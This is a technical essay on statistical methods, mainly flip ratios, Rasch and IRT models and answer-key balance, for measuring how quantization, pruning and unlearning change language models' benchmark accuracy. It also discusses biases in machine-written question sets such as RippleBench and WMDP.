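Selecting the questions with one run of the original model and measuring its accuracy with another would remove only some of the bias. In the mathematics example, it would lower the baseline from 100 percent to 92.8 percent. After 4-bit quantization, the same model missed 573 of the 2,261 selected problems, or 25.3 percent, but solved 371 that it had missed before, so its overall accuracy fell by only 4.0 points. Quantization seems to have changed far more answers than a rerun did, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and the selected problems can show only the losses because the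 original model had solved them all.

### Estimating the loss from answers that changed

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues drew attention to answers that change between right and wrong, which they called flips. Across several quantization methods, accuracy moved by no more than about 2 points while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. They found it puzzling that about as many answers became right as became wrong. They attributed this to wrong answers changing more easily, because they tend to have a small margin over the next-best option. For a 4-bit Llama2-70b on MMLU, 13.2 percent of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0 percent of the right ones.

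The Rasch model predicts that if a language model's ability stays the same, its answer to an item is as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Suppose the language model answers an item twice, independently, with the same chance p of being right each time. The chance of right then wrong is p(1 − p), and the chance of wrong then right is (1 − p)p. These are equal however easy or hard the item is. An imbalance is therefore a sign that ability has changed, and its size gives an estimate of the change.

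Let P be the original model's chance on an item and P′ the changed model's. If their answers are independent given the item, the expected ratio of losses to gains is

P(1 − P′) / ((1 − P)P′) = e^(θ − b) / e^(θ′ − b) = e^(θ − θ′).

The difficulty b cancels. Since the ratio is the same for every item, it also holds for the totals. If n10 is the number of answers that went from right to wrong and n01 the number that went from wrong to right, the estimated drop in ability is

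δ̂ = ln(n10 / n01)

with a standard error of about √(1/n10 + 1/n01). Applied to 1,000 questions from each of the two constructed sets above, a one-logit drop gives about 357 losses and 131 gains in the uniform set, and 198 and 73 in the mixed one. The accuracy losses differ by a factor of nearly two, but both ratios are close to e, so both estimates are one logit.

Kübler and colleagues use the same two counts in McNemar's test to test whether losses and gains are equally likely, but they do not convert the counts into a loss of ability. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts for Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with 4-bit weights.

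| Benchmark | Accuracy loss (points) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Estimated drop (logits) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.4 | 395 | 370 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPQA | 0.6 | 49 | 42 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| IFEval | 3.9 | 50 | 29 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| MATH | 4.0 | 573 | 371 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.5 | 712 | 532 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| MuSR | 0.4 | 37 | 34 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The accuracy loss on MATH is 2.7 times that on MMLU-Pro, but the estimated drop in ability is only 1.5 times as large. Part of the difference in accuracy loss may be because MATH has a larger share of borderline problems.

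One of the estimate's three assumptions is that the drop is the same for all items. We can test this by checking whether the ratio of losses to gains is the same on every benchmark. It is not for the 4-bit model, where a chi-squared test gives 16.6 on 5 degrees of freedom. A value that large would occur by chance about once in 200 times if the ratio were the same. For a version that keeps the original weights but stores intermediate results in 8 bits, the statistic is 5.0, and a single drop of 0.17 logits, with a standard error of 0.04, fits all six benchmarks.

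Another assumption is that models never get answers right by guessing. With four answer options, a real drop of one logit gives an estimate of 0.95 on a question two logits below the model's original ability, but only 0.47 on a question one logit above it. Guessing thus pulls the estimate towards zero, most strongly on hard questions. The two largest estimates in the table come from IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and MATH. Neither has answer options to guess from, so guessing might account for some of the variation between benchmarks.

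Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. The original and changed models share most of what they know, so both may do unusually well on the same question. If the advantage is equal for both, it acts like a lower difficulty and cancels. But language models often answer with no randomness. When Kübler and colleagues reran the unmodified model, none of its 12,032 MMLU-Pro scores changed. Flips between right and wrong answers on such a test therefore come from the intervention itself, which improves performance on some questions and worsens it on others. The ratio then compares the intervention's average effect with how much that effect varies across questions, so an intervention whose effect varies less will get a larger estimate for the same average effect.

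In Kübler and colleagues' counts, the 4-bit model lost 1.73 points of accuracy overall, and an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-weight Llama lost 0.61 with MATH excluded. Yet their estimated drops in ability are almost the same, at 0.28 and 0.29 logits. Either the larger model had fewer borderline questions or its quantization scattered the answers less. Sampling many answers to each question from both models would help separate these explanations, because it directly measures each model's chance of answering correctly.

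Flips alone do not indicate damage. Rerunning the unmodified model, or moving it to different hardware or software, changed 1.3 to 2.8 percent of its scores without a significant loss of accuracy.

### Quantization losses on the logit scale

Whether harder tasks suffer more from quantization depends partly on the scale used to measure the loss. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used FlatQuant to reduce a 32-billion-weight reasoning model to 4 bits throughout. The model lost 4.17 points on AIME-120 (competition mathematics), 1.40 on MATH-500 (mathematics of mixed difficulty) and 0.00 on GSM8K (primary school mathematics), and they concluded that quantization does more harm on harder tasks.

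The table converts their accuracies to log-odds and adds MXFP4, a cruder 4-bit method they tested on the same model.

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | FlatQuant accuracy | FlatQuant loss (logits) | MXFP4 accuracy | MXFP4 loss (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-120 | 61.67 | 57.50 | 0.17 | 35.83 | 1.06 |
| MATH-500 | 96.40 | 95.00 | 0.34 | 93.20 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 94.39 | 94.39 | 0.00 | 93.33 | 0.18 |

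In logits, the loss under FlatQuant is twice as large on MATH-500 as on AIME-120, although in percentage points it is larger on AIME-120. But these losses amount to only 5 of 120 problems on AIME-120 and 7 of 500 on MATH-500. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard errors are about 0.26 and 0.32 logits, so we cannot tell from these three results which task suffered more.

MXFP4 provides better evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion. Its losses are much larger, and AIME-120 remains the worst affected on the logit scale. The same order appears in QwQ-32B, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model and two Llama models. QwQ-32B, for example, loses 1.74, 0.84 and 0.28 logits on the three benchmarks. The two smallest Qwen models failed almost completely under MXFP4, so their losses cannot be compared in this way. The curvature of the logistic function cannot explain the order of the losses.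 A more likely reason is that hard problems need longer solutions, which give small errors more chances to accumulate.

These conversions are still approximate, because they use the log-odds of the average accuracy. In the mixed set of 99 and 51 percent questions, a drop of one logit on every question lowers the average from 75 to 62.5 percent, which converts to a drop of only 0.59 logits. A model tested on a benchmark with a wide spread of difficulties will therefore seem to have lost less ability than it did. Comparing answers to each problem before and after the change would avoid this.

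The relation between difficulty and damage also varies between models. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) examined 4-bit versions of two code-writing models with seven billion weights each. CodeLlama's losses differed significantly with prompt complexity under five of six quantization techniques, while Qwen2.5-Coder was largely insensitive to complexity. The paper suggests that Qwen's broader training made it more robust. The prompts may also have been borderline for CodeLlama and easy for Qwen. The paper measured complexity by prompt length and entropy, which cannot distinguish between these explanations.

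### Pruning that does not act like one drop in ability

In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) report the most detailed test of uniform damage. They sampled original and pruned models 2,048 times on each of 30 competition problems to estimate the chance of success on each problem, instead of relying on a single answer. They also measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solved at least once.

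They first calculated what coverage would be if pruning reduced the chance of success on every problem in the same proportion. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 40 percent of the width of its feed-forward layers removed, the predicted coverage was 92.1 percent, but the pruned model reached only 63.3 percent. The 95 percent interval for the 28.7-point gap runs from 13.4 to 45.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to which problems happened to be in the test.

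A proportional loss is not an equal loss of ability, as the earlier percentages showed. Song and Zheng also multiplied the odds of success on every problem by the same factor, which shifts every logit by the same amount. This reduced the gap to 12.6 points, or about four problems, so more than half of the apparent unevenness came from defining "uniform" as a proportional loss. The rest remained because pruning had eliminated success on some problems that a common shift would have left occasionally solvable.

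Not every kind of pruning behaved this way. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each word. When Song and Zheng removed 75 percent of the experts, coverage was 96.7 percent and the proportional assumption predicted 95.2 percent.

They also found that problems that start with equal accuracy can lose very different amounts of it. They took programming problems that the original model had solved in all 512 attempts and grouped them by the length of its answers. After 30 percent feed-forward pruning, accuracy fell to 65.0 percent on the problems with shorter answers and to 29.9 percent on those with longer ones.

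The ceiling on measured accuracy makes this comparison less conclusive. A problem with one failure in ten thousand attempts and a problem with one in a million would both usually score 512 out of 512, though they are 4.6 logits apart. The two groups differ by only 1.5 logits after pruning, so the ceiling could have hidden a difference of that size before pruning. However, an equal drop in both groups would explain both results only if it exceeded eight logits. Song and Zheng's wider comparison is more persuasive. They grouped programming problems by original success rate, in bands two percentage points wide, and problems with longer answers lost more accuracy at every level of feed-forward pruning in both models tested. Among the competition problems, those with longer answers lost more accuracy in only 8 of 16 cases.

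A drop in ability that is the same for every problem also cannot change which of two problems is easier. Song and Zheng found two pairs of problems whose order reversed in Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it with 20 percent of its experts removed. If the sampled answers are independent, any rule that converts old success rates into new ones without changing their order must be wrong by at least 25.5 points on some problem. Allowing for dependence within groups of answers reduces this bound to 6.4 points but does not remove the reversals in the full sample. No single value of θ′ can describe the damage to such a model, so the analysis needs effects that vary by problem.

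## What machine-written questions add to the result

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote all of RippleBench's questions, and patterns in its questions can make an intervention look more or less damaging than it was. For example, Rinberg and colleagues report that the correct option is A for 10.2 percent of the questions, B for 37.6 percent, C for 44.1 percent and D for 8.1 percent. They argue that this imbalance does not affect the ripple curves, because the original and changed models answer the same questions.

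Other models also distribute correct answers unevenly. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Tang, Duan and Cai had ten language models write multiple-choice questions. Llama models tended to put the correct answer in A, Qwen and DeepSeek models in B, and Gemini models in B or C. Nearly all the models underused D. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), GPT-4o put the correct answer in B or C about 80 percent of the time, almost the same share as in RippleBench. The instructions for RippleBench specified plausible wrong options but not a balanced answer key.

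### When an uneven answer key cancels

Let k_j be the share of questions whose correct option is j, and let p_j and p′_j be the accuracy of the original and changed models on those questions. The measured loss is

Σ k_j (p_j − p′_j).

With a balanced key, every k_j would be 1/4. The two keys give the same result if accuracy falls equally for every correct letter, but usually different results if the intervention also changes which letters the model prefers. A model so damaged that it always picks C would score 44.1 percent on RippleBench, and one that always picks D would score 8.1 percent, though neither uses any knowledge.

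Smaller changes matter too. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, choosing letter j with probability g_j. Its accuracy is

s + (1 − s)G, where G = Σ k_j g_j.

In a constructed example, the original model knows 60 percent of the answers, guesses evenly on the rest, and scores 70 percent. If an intervention leaves its knowledge intact but makes all its guesses C, its score rises to 77.6 percent. If all its guesses are D instead, its score falls to 63.2 percent, which looks like a side effect of nearly 7 points. The uneven answer key can also hide a real loss. A model that always guesses C would still score 70 percent after its knowledge had fallen from 60 to 46 percent.

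Even an unchanged preference for one letter affects the measured size of a real loss, which is (s − s′)(1 − G), though it cannot create a loss where the model has lost no knowledge. This can alter the slope of a ripple curve, because a model guesses more often near the target. If an unlearned model knows 20 percent of the answers near the target and 60 percent far away, its accuracy rises by 22 points between the two when its guesses are always C, and by 37 points when they are always D.

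With a balanced answer key, G is 1/4 however the model's guesses are spread across the letters, so the problem disappears in this simple model of guessing. Researchers could get most of the benefit from the existing questions by calculating accuracy for each correct letter and averaging the four results. At a distance with 2,700 questions, about 220 would have D as the correct answer. For a model with 70 percent accuracy, the standard error would rise only from 0.9 to about 1.1 points.

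### Do interventions change which answers a model prefers?

The best evidence comes from Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, who analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their latent space item response model extends the Rasch model. In the notation used here, the log-odds that model m answers item i correctly are

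θ_m − b_i − ‖z_m − w_i‖.

The last term is the distance between the model and the item on a two-dimensional map estimated from the answers. A model does better on items close to it than its ability alone would predict.

Items with the same correct answer often clustered on the map. On the Web of Lies task, one model got all 122 questions whose correct answer was "Yes" right and all 128 whose correct answer was "No" wrong. Another model did the reverse. From their accuracies alone, 49 and 51 percent, the two models would have seemed about equally able.

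Luo and colleagues also compared CPO and RDPO, two versions of a Mistral model with seven billion weights that were fine-tuned by different methods. CPO got 2,514 questions right and RDPO got 2,531. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, they got 109 and 113 out of 250. Yet CPO was about 30 points more accurate when the correct answer was A, and RDPO was about 35 points more accurate when it was C. If these differences carried over to RippleBench, with no difference on B and D, replacing RDPO with CPO would appear to lower accuracy by 12.4 points, compared with 1.3 points on a balanced key. Luo and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so most pairs probably differ less, but it shows that the choice of fine-tuning method can matter this much.

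To measure the effect across all the models, the researchers added a term δ_{m,c} for how well model m does when the correct answer is c. They then ranked the models with and without the term's average contribution. A Phi model fell from 396th to 814th and a DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th, although their totals differed by only 14 correct answers. The typical change was much smaller. Half the models moved 61 places or fewer, or 22 or fewer when the analysis let the effect differ by task. The correct answers include words such as "Yes" and "No" as well as letters, so these effects are not purely preferences for letters.

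For unlearning, *Leak@k* (2025) gives a more direct indication. It added a fifth option to WMDP's biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose this option 12.4 percent of the time, which rose to 94.2 percent after negative preference optimization. RippleBench has no such option, so a model that would otherwise decline has to choose one of the four letters. Its score could be well above or well below chance depending on which letter it chooses. Rinberg and colleagues report accuracies but not the letters chosen, so we do not know how much this affected their curves.

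### The gap between WMDP and its nearest neighbours

Rinberg and colleagues found that unlearned models are much less accurate on WMDP's own questions than on RippleBench's questions about the closest topics. They call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. Their main explanation is that current unlearning methods are very narrow, suppressing particular wordings but leaving most of the underlying concept intact. They add that some of the closest topics are misleading matches, caused by words with several meanings.

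Some evidence for narrow unlearning does not depend on questions. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how well models predict text. After representation misdirection, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose about 10,000-fold on the material to be forgotten, about 100-fold on other material from the same field, and not at all on general text. The damage was concentrated on the target but clearly reached neighbouring material.

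They also measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the model's predictions to its individual weights, and this effect was less concentrated on the target text. Sensitivity changed by 7.05 percent for the target text and 6.04 percent for the neighbouring text, with overlapping 95 percent intervals, compared with 0.24 percent for general text. With an adaptive version of the same method, it changed slightly more for the neighbouring text than for the target. We can't determine from either this measure or perplexity whether a model has suppressed the wording of a question.

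Wording is a puzzling explanation, because WMDP supplies texts for unlearning that are separate from its questions. *SHRED* (2026) compared the two and found that, for 92.9 percent of the biology questions, at least one longer word from the correct answer appeared in the texts, but many of these matches were coincidental. It concludes that a substantial fraction of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the texts. If unlearning also lowers accuracy on those questions, its effect extends beyond the wording of the texts. Developers could still fit a method to the WMDP questions indirectly, by choosing the settings that score best on them. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) warns that benchmarks of this kind encourage such overfitting.

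Part of the gap may reflect topic distance, because even the nearest article to a seed topic is a different article. Rinberg and colleagues note that the gap is substantially smaller when they plot accuracy against cosine similarity instead of rank.

Differences between the questions could explain the rest. WMDP's questions are expert-level, whereas Claude wrote RippleBench's questions from short lists of facts in Wikipedia articles. Suppose the original model scores 70 percent on the WMDP questions and 90 percent on their neighbours, with four options per question and a = 1. Losing one logit of ability on both would lower these scores to 52 and 78 percent. The unlearned model would then score 26 points lower on WMDP than on the neighbours. Its accuracy would have fallen by 18 points on WMDP but only 12 on the neighbours, even though it had lost the same amount of ability on both.

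Rinberg and colleagues reject this kind of explanation because their human study found no decline in question quality with distance. But the workers in that study answered only machine-written questions, so the results can't show whether those questions differ from WMDP's.

Human-written questions also contain clues that have nothing to do with the subject. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 WMDP questions on cybersecurity after an attack meant to recover unlearned knowledge. Accuracy rose on 21 of them, and the correct answer was the longest option in 52 percent of those 21, about twice the rate expected by chance. A model can use such a clue without knowing the answer. If the clue is more common in one set of questions than in the other, an unlearned model will keep more of its accuracy on that set. It would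 be easy to check both WMDP and RippleBench by counting how often the correct option is the longest.

Wrong options can also affect a model's accuracy. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2" in questions that an unlearned model was supposed to still answer. The unlearned model's accuracy fell sharply, while the original model's generally rose. Questions about topics near the target probably mention viruses and toxins in their wrong options more often than distant questions do. Some of the accuracy loss near the target may therefore be a reaction to these words, even when the model still knows the correct answer.

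A better test would compare WMDP's questions with machine-written questions on the same seed topics. RippleBench already has 2,466 questions on 503 seed topics, so researchers could start with those. They should compare the estimated drops in ability, for example from the ratio of lost to gained answers, not just the falls in accuracy. If the drops are similar, the gap is mainly due to difficulty. If the drop is much larger on WMDP, unlearning is probably narrow, but the two sets may still test different facts about each topic.

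A third set of questions that reworded each WMDP question but kept the fact it tests, the options and the correct answer would help with that problem. If unlearned models recovered on the reworded questions, Rinberg and colleagues would be right that the methods suppress wording. If the models did equally badly on both versions but well on the other machine-written questions, the cause would more likely be the facts those questions test or how they were constructed.

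### Are machine-written questions easier?

The difficulty explanation would be more convincing if machine-written questions were generally easier, and there is some evidence that they are. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on reasoning about quantities). They kept a question only if one of them judged it valid and at least two of three people agreed on its answer. All five language models scored higher on the machine-written questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP and 0.4 to 14 points on CondaQA.

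The filtering may explain part of this, because questions with undisputed answers tend to be easier. Familiarity is unlikely to be the main reason, since GPT-4-Turbo gained only 3 points on the CondaQA questions it had written. Llama-3.3-70B was a partial exception, as it did worse on some groups of related CondaQA questions in the machine-written version. The ranking of the models also changed, with GPT-4o going from the lowest accuracy of the five on the human-written questions to the highest on the machine-written ones.

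Researchers who judged the questions often preferred the machine-written ones, which followed the instructions more closely. Checking that machine-written questions are valid, as Rinberg and colleagues did, therefore does not show that the questions are as hard as human-written ones.

But machine-written tests need not be easy. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for questions at ten levels of difficulty, then measured the average error rate of a group of models on the hardest fifth.

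| Human-written test used for comparison | Human-written | Simple instructions | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 75.2% | 63.5% | 76.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.1% | 58.7% | 75.9% |
| HellaSwag | 56.9% | 62.6% | 70.8% |

With simple instructions, the machine-written questions were easier than the human-written ones on two tests and harder on the third. The requested difficulty was almost uncorrelated with the actual difficulty, with a correlation of 0.021 on MMLU-Pro. The improved method gradually made the questions harder by using earlier difficult questions as examples, and its questions were at least as hard as the human-written ones on all three tests.

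Some of the apparent difficulty came from wrong answer keys. In the mathematics test, the error rate on the hardest questions fell from 65.9 to 55.7 percent after the generator began checking its work at each step. RippleBench's generator worked from lists of facts, which should make wrong keys less common, but its instructions did not control difficulty.

### Models that write their own tests

Models tend to do unusually well on tests they wrote. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write tests and take one another's. They divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group to adjust for the test's difficulty. On average, this relative score was 0.103 higher on a model's own mathematics test than on a human-written one, and 0.058 higher in language understanding.

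The researchers attribute most of the advantage to wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key is likely to repeat it when taking the test and get credit for a wrong answer. Wrong keys accounted for 67 percent of the combined effect in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding. The choice of questions accounted for 18 and 11 percent, and the style of writing for 15 and 9 percent. The researchers estimated these shares using OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators, so some errors in the "human" labels may remain.

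None of the unlearned models in RippleBench was a Claude model, so Claude's questions were not used to test Claude itself. Subtracting the scores before and after unlearning would also remove any advantage that stayed the same. The risk is greater when an intervention changes the advantage. For example, a model fine-tuned on text that Claude wrote may learn some of Claude's style and mistakes. Its score on a Claude-written test could then rise even if its knowledge had not improved, and that gain could hide a real side effect.

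### Questions the generator refused to write

Claude may also have refused to write questions about the most dangerous topics. Rinberg and colleagues removed 5,852 refusals from 2,729,960 rows (0.2 percent), where each row is one question at one distance. They do not say at which distances the refusals occurred. If all of them fell within the ten ranks closest to the seed topics, they would make up about 21 percent of the rows there.

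The question counts weakly suggest that question writing went wrong more often on the seed topics. At five questions each, the 503 seed topics should have 2,515 questions, but they have 2,466, a shortfall of 1.9 percent, compared with 0.16 percent across all 70,706 topics. Refusals could explain the difference, but so could duplicate questions or badly formatted output.

Missing dangerous questions would probably make the damage near the target look too small, because unlearning aims to remove the knowledge those questions test. Their absence could also widen the gap between WMDP and its neighbours, if WMDP includes questions about hazardous details that Claude avoided. Counting the refusals at each distance would show how serious the problem is.

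### Better ways to build the questions

A simple program can balance the answer key by shuffling the options after the generator has written them. Asking the generator to balance the key itself is less reliable. When Tang and colleagues tried this, larger models and those trained to reason did well, but smaller models still struggled. Questions with options such as "All of the above" need care when shuffled. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of Portuguese law, found 18 such questions and either kept their order or moved only the other options.

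A more thorough method is to ask each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) did this and found that some models avoided option D. The average over the four versions was still close to the ordinary score, because the correct answers in the original test were already spread roughly evenly across the positions. Asking four times takes more queries than shuffling once, but it shows whether a model chooses an answer for its content or its position.

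Researchers should move the text of the options, not just change their letters. When Luo and colleagues relabeled the options without moving them, models kept the same option 57 percent of the time and the same letter only 19 percent of the time. Researchers should also record which letters a model chooses. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about scientific papers had an unremarkable accuracy of 84 percent on 50 questions, but it chose D 22 times.

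Correcting for answer preferences afterwards is a poor substitute. Luo and colleagues tried this with 17 models and compared the rankings with those from scoring the text of the options without showing letters. The correlation between the rankings fell from 0.98 before the correction to 0.88 after it.

To check whether a ripple curve depends on which model wrote the questions, two generators from different companies could write questions from the same facts about the same articles, at every distance. If the estimated loss of ability falls equally fast on both sets, the slope is probably not due to either generator's individual habits. Using several generators also reduces the advantage any one of them gets from being tested on its own questions. In *SILENCER*, simply combining tests from seven generators instead of three reduced the average self-bias from 0.031 to 0.008. Habits that the generators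 share, such as avoiding dangerous details, would still affect the questions.

Only human-written questions can reveal those shared habits, and they need to cover distant topics as well as the target. Suppose people and a language model each write 400 questions near the target and 400 far from it, all about different articles. If 20 percent of answers change from right to wrong and 8 percent from wrong to right, the average loss in each group of 400 has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The difference between the human-written and machine-written questions in how much the loss declines from near to far would have a standard error of about 5.2 points, so the 800 human-written questions could reliably detect only a large effect of authorship. Halving that error would take four times as many questions.

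## Estimating difficulty from the answers of many models

Knowing how hard each question is for language models makes it easier to compare human-written questions with machine-written ones, or near questions with distant ones. Calibration estimates this difficulty from the answers of many models. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, and each cell records whether the model answered correctly.

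Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, built such a table from eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. A "correct" answer is whatever the benchmark rewards, and "ability" is the tendency to give such answers, but the statistical problems are the same as in a test of knowledge. The researchers collected one answer per model and item, then removed items without usable scores and items on which every model scored the same, leaving 5,067 of the original 5,255.

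The table can also come from published results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) took its table from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that had answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six benchmarks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository of results for individual questions and fits an IRT model to some of those results.

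### From answers to difficulties

The Rasch model shows how a table of answers can reveal difficulty when nobody knows the models' abilities. Take two items with difficulties b₁ and b₂. For a model of ability θ, the chance of getting only item 1 right, divided by the chance of getting only item 2 right, is

e^(θ − b₁) / e^(θ − b₂) = e^(b₂ − b₁).

The ability cancels, just as difficulty cancelled when we compared the same item before and after an intervention. Suppose 60 models get item 1 right and item 2 wrong, and 20 do the reverse. Item 2 is then harder by about ln(60/20) = 1.1 logits, with a standard error of 0.26.

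When there are thousands of items, software fits them all together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used marginal maximum likelihood, which assumes that the models' abilities follow a normal distribution and finds the difficulties and discriminations that make the observed answers most probable. It then holds those values fixed and estimates each model's ability.

The abilities of real sets of models may not be normally distributed. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language model benchmarks. The classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable estimates of item properties and unreliable model rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

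The last step is to check the estimates on models that were not used in the calibration. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on 75 percent of their models, used the results to choose short tests, and used those tests to predict the full scores of the other 25 percent. Over 20 random splits, a chosen 25-item test of refusal strictness had a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. For a third group of benchmarks, on harm that depends on context, the errors were almost equal (0.065 and 0.067). They also tried choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers, which worked well for tests of about ten items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

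Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten levels of estimated difficulty and tested Qwen3 models, which they had not used for calibration. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest level to the hardest, which supports the estimated order, though the leaderboard probably included earlier Qwen models.

### Why some estimates diverge

If every model answers an item correctly, its difficulty b has no finite estimate, because lowering b always makes that result more probable. The best-fitting value is minus infinity, or plus infinity if every model fails.

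Difficulty estimates for items that nearly all models pass are finite, but they depend on very few answers. Suppose for simplicity that all 192 models have equal ability. If 191 of them pass an item, the log-odds of success are ln(191/1) = 5.25. If one more model fails, they are ln(190/2) = 4.55, so one answer changes the estimated difficulty by 0.7 logits. On an item that half the models pass, one answer changes it by only 0.02 logits.

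Discrimination, a, can also grow without limit, because a steeper curve always fits better when every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails. When a is close to zero, success hardly depends on ability, so many values of b fit about equally well. If a is exactly zero, the item can't show a loss of ability either. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found many such items in MMLU's mathematics questions. In high school mathematics, 121 of 270 items had an estimated discrimination of exactly zero, compared with 5 of 193 in high school government and politics.

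Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dealt with divergence by adding priors, which are assumptions made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. A prior pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values. To test the effect of the priors, they randomly split the models into two halves and calibrated the items separately on each. They then picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other.

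| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent quality of the best items was noise. Choosing the items with the highest values favours those whose values were high by chance in the first half. The same regression to the mean affects a test made up only of questions the original model got right. With priors, the best items still lost between a quarter and a third of their discrimination.

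The improvement is also partly a result of the method. A prior strong enough to make every discrimination equal would produce 100 percent retention without providing any information about the items. The researchers report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, so this effect does not explain all of the improvement. Still, accuracy on held-out models is a better test than retention.

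### One parameter or two

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer the two-parameter model, which gives each item its own discrimination. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. The two-parameter model also scored better on all eight under the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit to the data with a penalty for each parameter. But the one-parameter model scored better on seven of the eight under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which has a larger penalty.

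The disagreement comes from the number of extra parameters. AIC adds a penalty of 2 points for each one, while BIC adds the logarithm of the number of models, here about 5.1. On OR-Bench-Hard, which has 1,318 items, AIC favoured the two-parameter model by 787 points and BIC favoured the one-parameter model by 3,319. The researchers disregard the BIC result as a product of its penalty, and point out that the estimated discriminations differ by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark.

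That spread is weaker evidence than it seems, because the split-half test shows that high discriminations are partly noise. AIC is not very reliable here either. When the same researchers tested how many separate abilities the benchmarks measure, AIC kept improving up to four, the largest number they tried, so they turned to held-out models. Held-out models would also be the best way to choose between one parameter and two.

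Other researchers have preferred the simpler one-parameter model. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used it for the main results of an experiment with only eight calibration models, because the two-parameter model usually needs more test-takers. Kordi and colleagues used one parameter even with thousands of models. A reasonable rule is to use one parameter with a few dozen models and two parameters with priors when there are hundreds.

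The choice affects how we interpret side effects. A half-logit drop in ability lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5 on a question with discrimination a = 1 and by 1.0 on a question with a = 2. If questions near the target discriminate more sharply, a one-parameter analysis would make a uniform loss of ability look like extra damage near the target.

Adding a floor for guessing improved AIC on only one of the safety benchmarks. But these benchmarks are little guide to guessing, because the models wrote their own answers instead of picking from a list. Questions with four options, like RippleBench's, still need a floor.

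### Using probabilities instead of right and wrong

Two models that give the correct option probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 will both choose it, so a right-or-wrong score treats them as equal. Truong and colleagues kept the difference between such models by modeling the probabilities themselves with Beta-IRT, a version of IRT in which the usual formula σ(a(θ − b)) predicts the average probability and a beta distribution describes how individual values vary around it.

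In their simulation of 100 items, the one-parameter version recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from only two models, while right-or-wrong scores needed at least 64 models for comparable accuracy. But the simulated probabilities followed the formula almost exactly, with random errors of about 0.01, so a single probability P from a model of ability θ nearly determines an item's difficulty, b = θ − ln(P/(1 − P)). Two real models would not be enough, because no formula with one ability per model can predict exactly which questions each model answers correctly.

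Takayama and Shimizu combined right-or-wrong scores and probabilities in one analysis, and in their simulations the gain was smaller but still large. When they started with right-or-wrong scores from 100 models, adding probabilities from another 50 improved the item estimates slightly more than adding right-or-wrong scores from another 100. Adding right-or-wrong scores from some models to probabilities from 100 others made the estimates worse at first, because the method gave the noisier scores the same weight as the probabilities.

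The simulations assumed that right-or-wrong scores and probabilities have the same average, which was not true of the real data. For 22 models with both on MMLU, right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. We would expect this if models always choose their most probable option. For example, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question has an average probability of 60 percent but an accuracy of 100 percent. Researchers therefore need to score the original and changed models in the same way.

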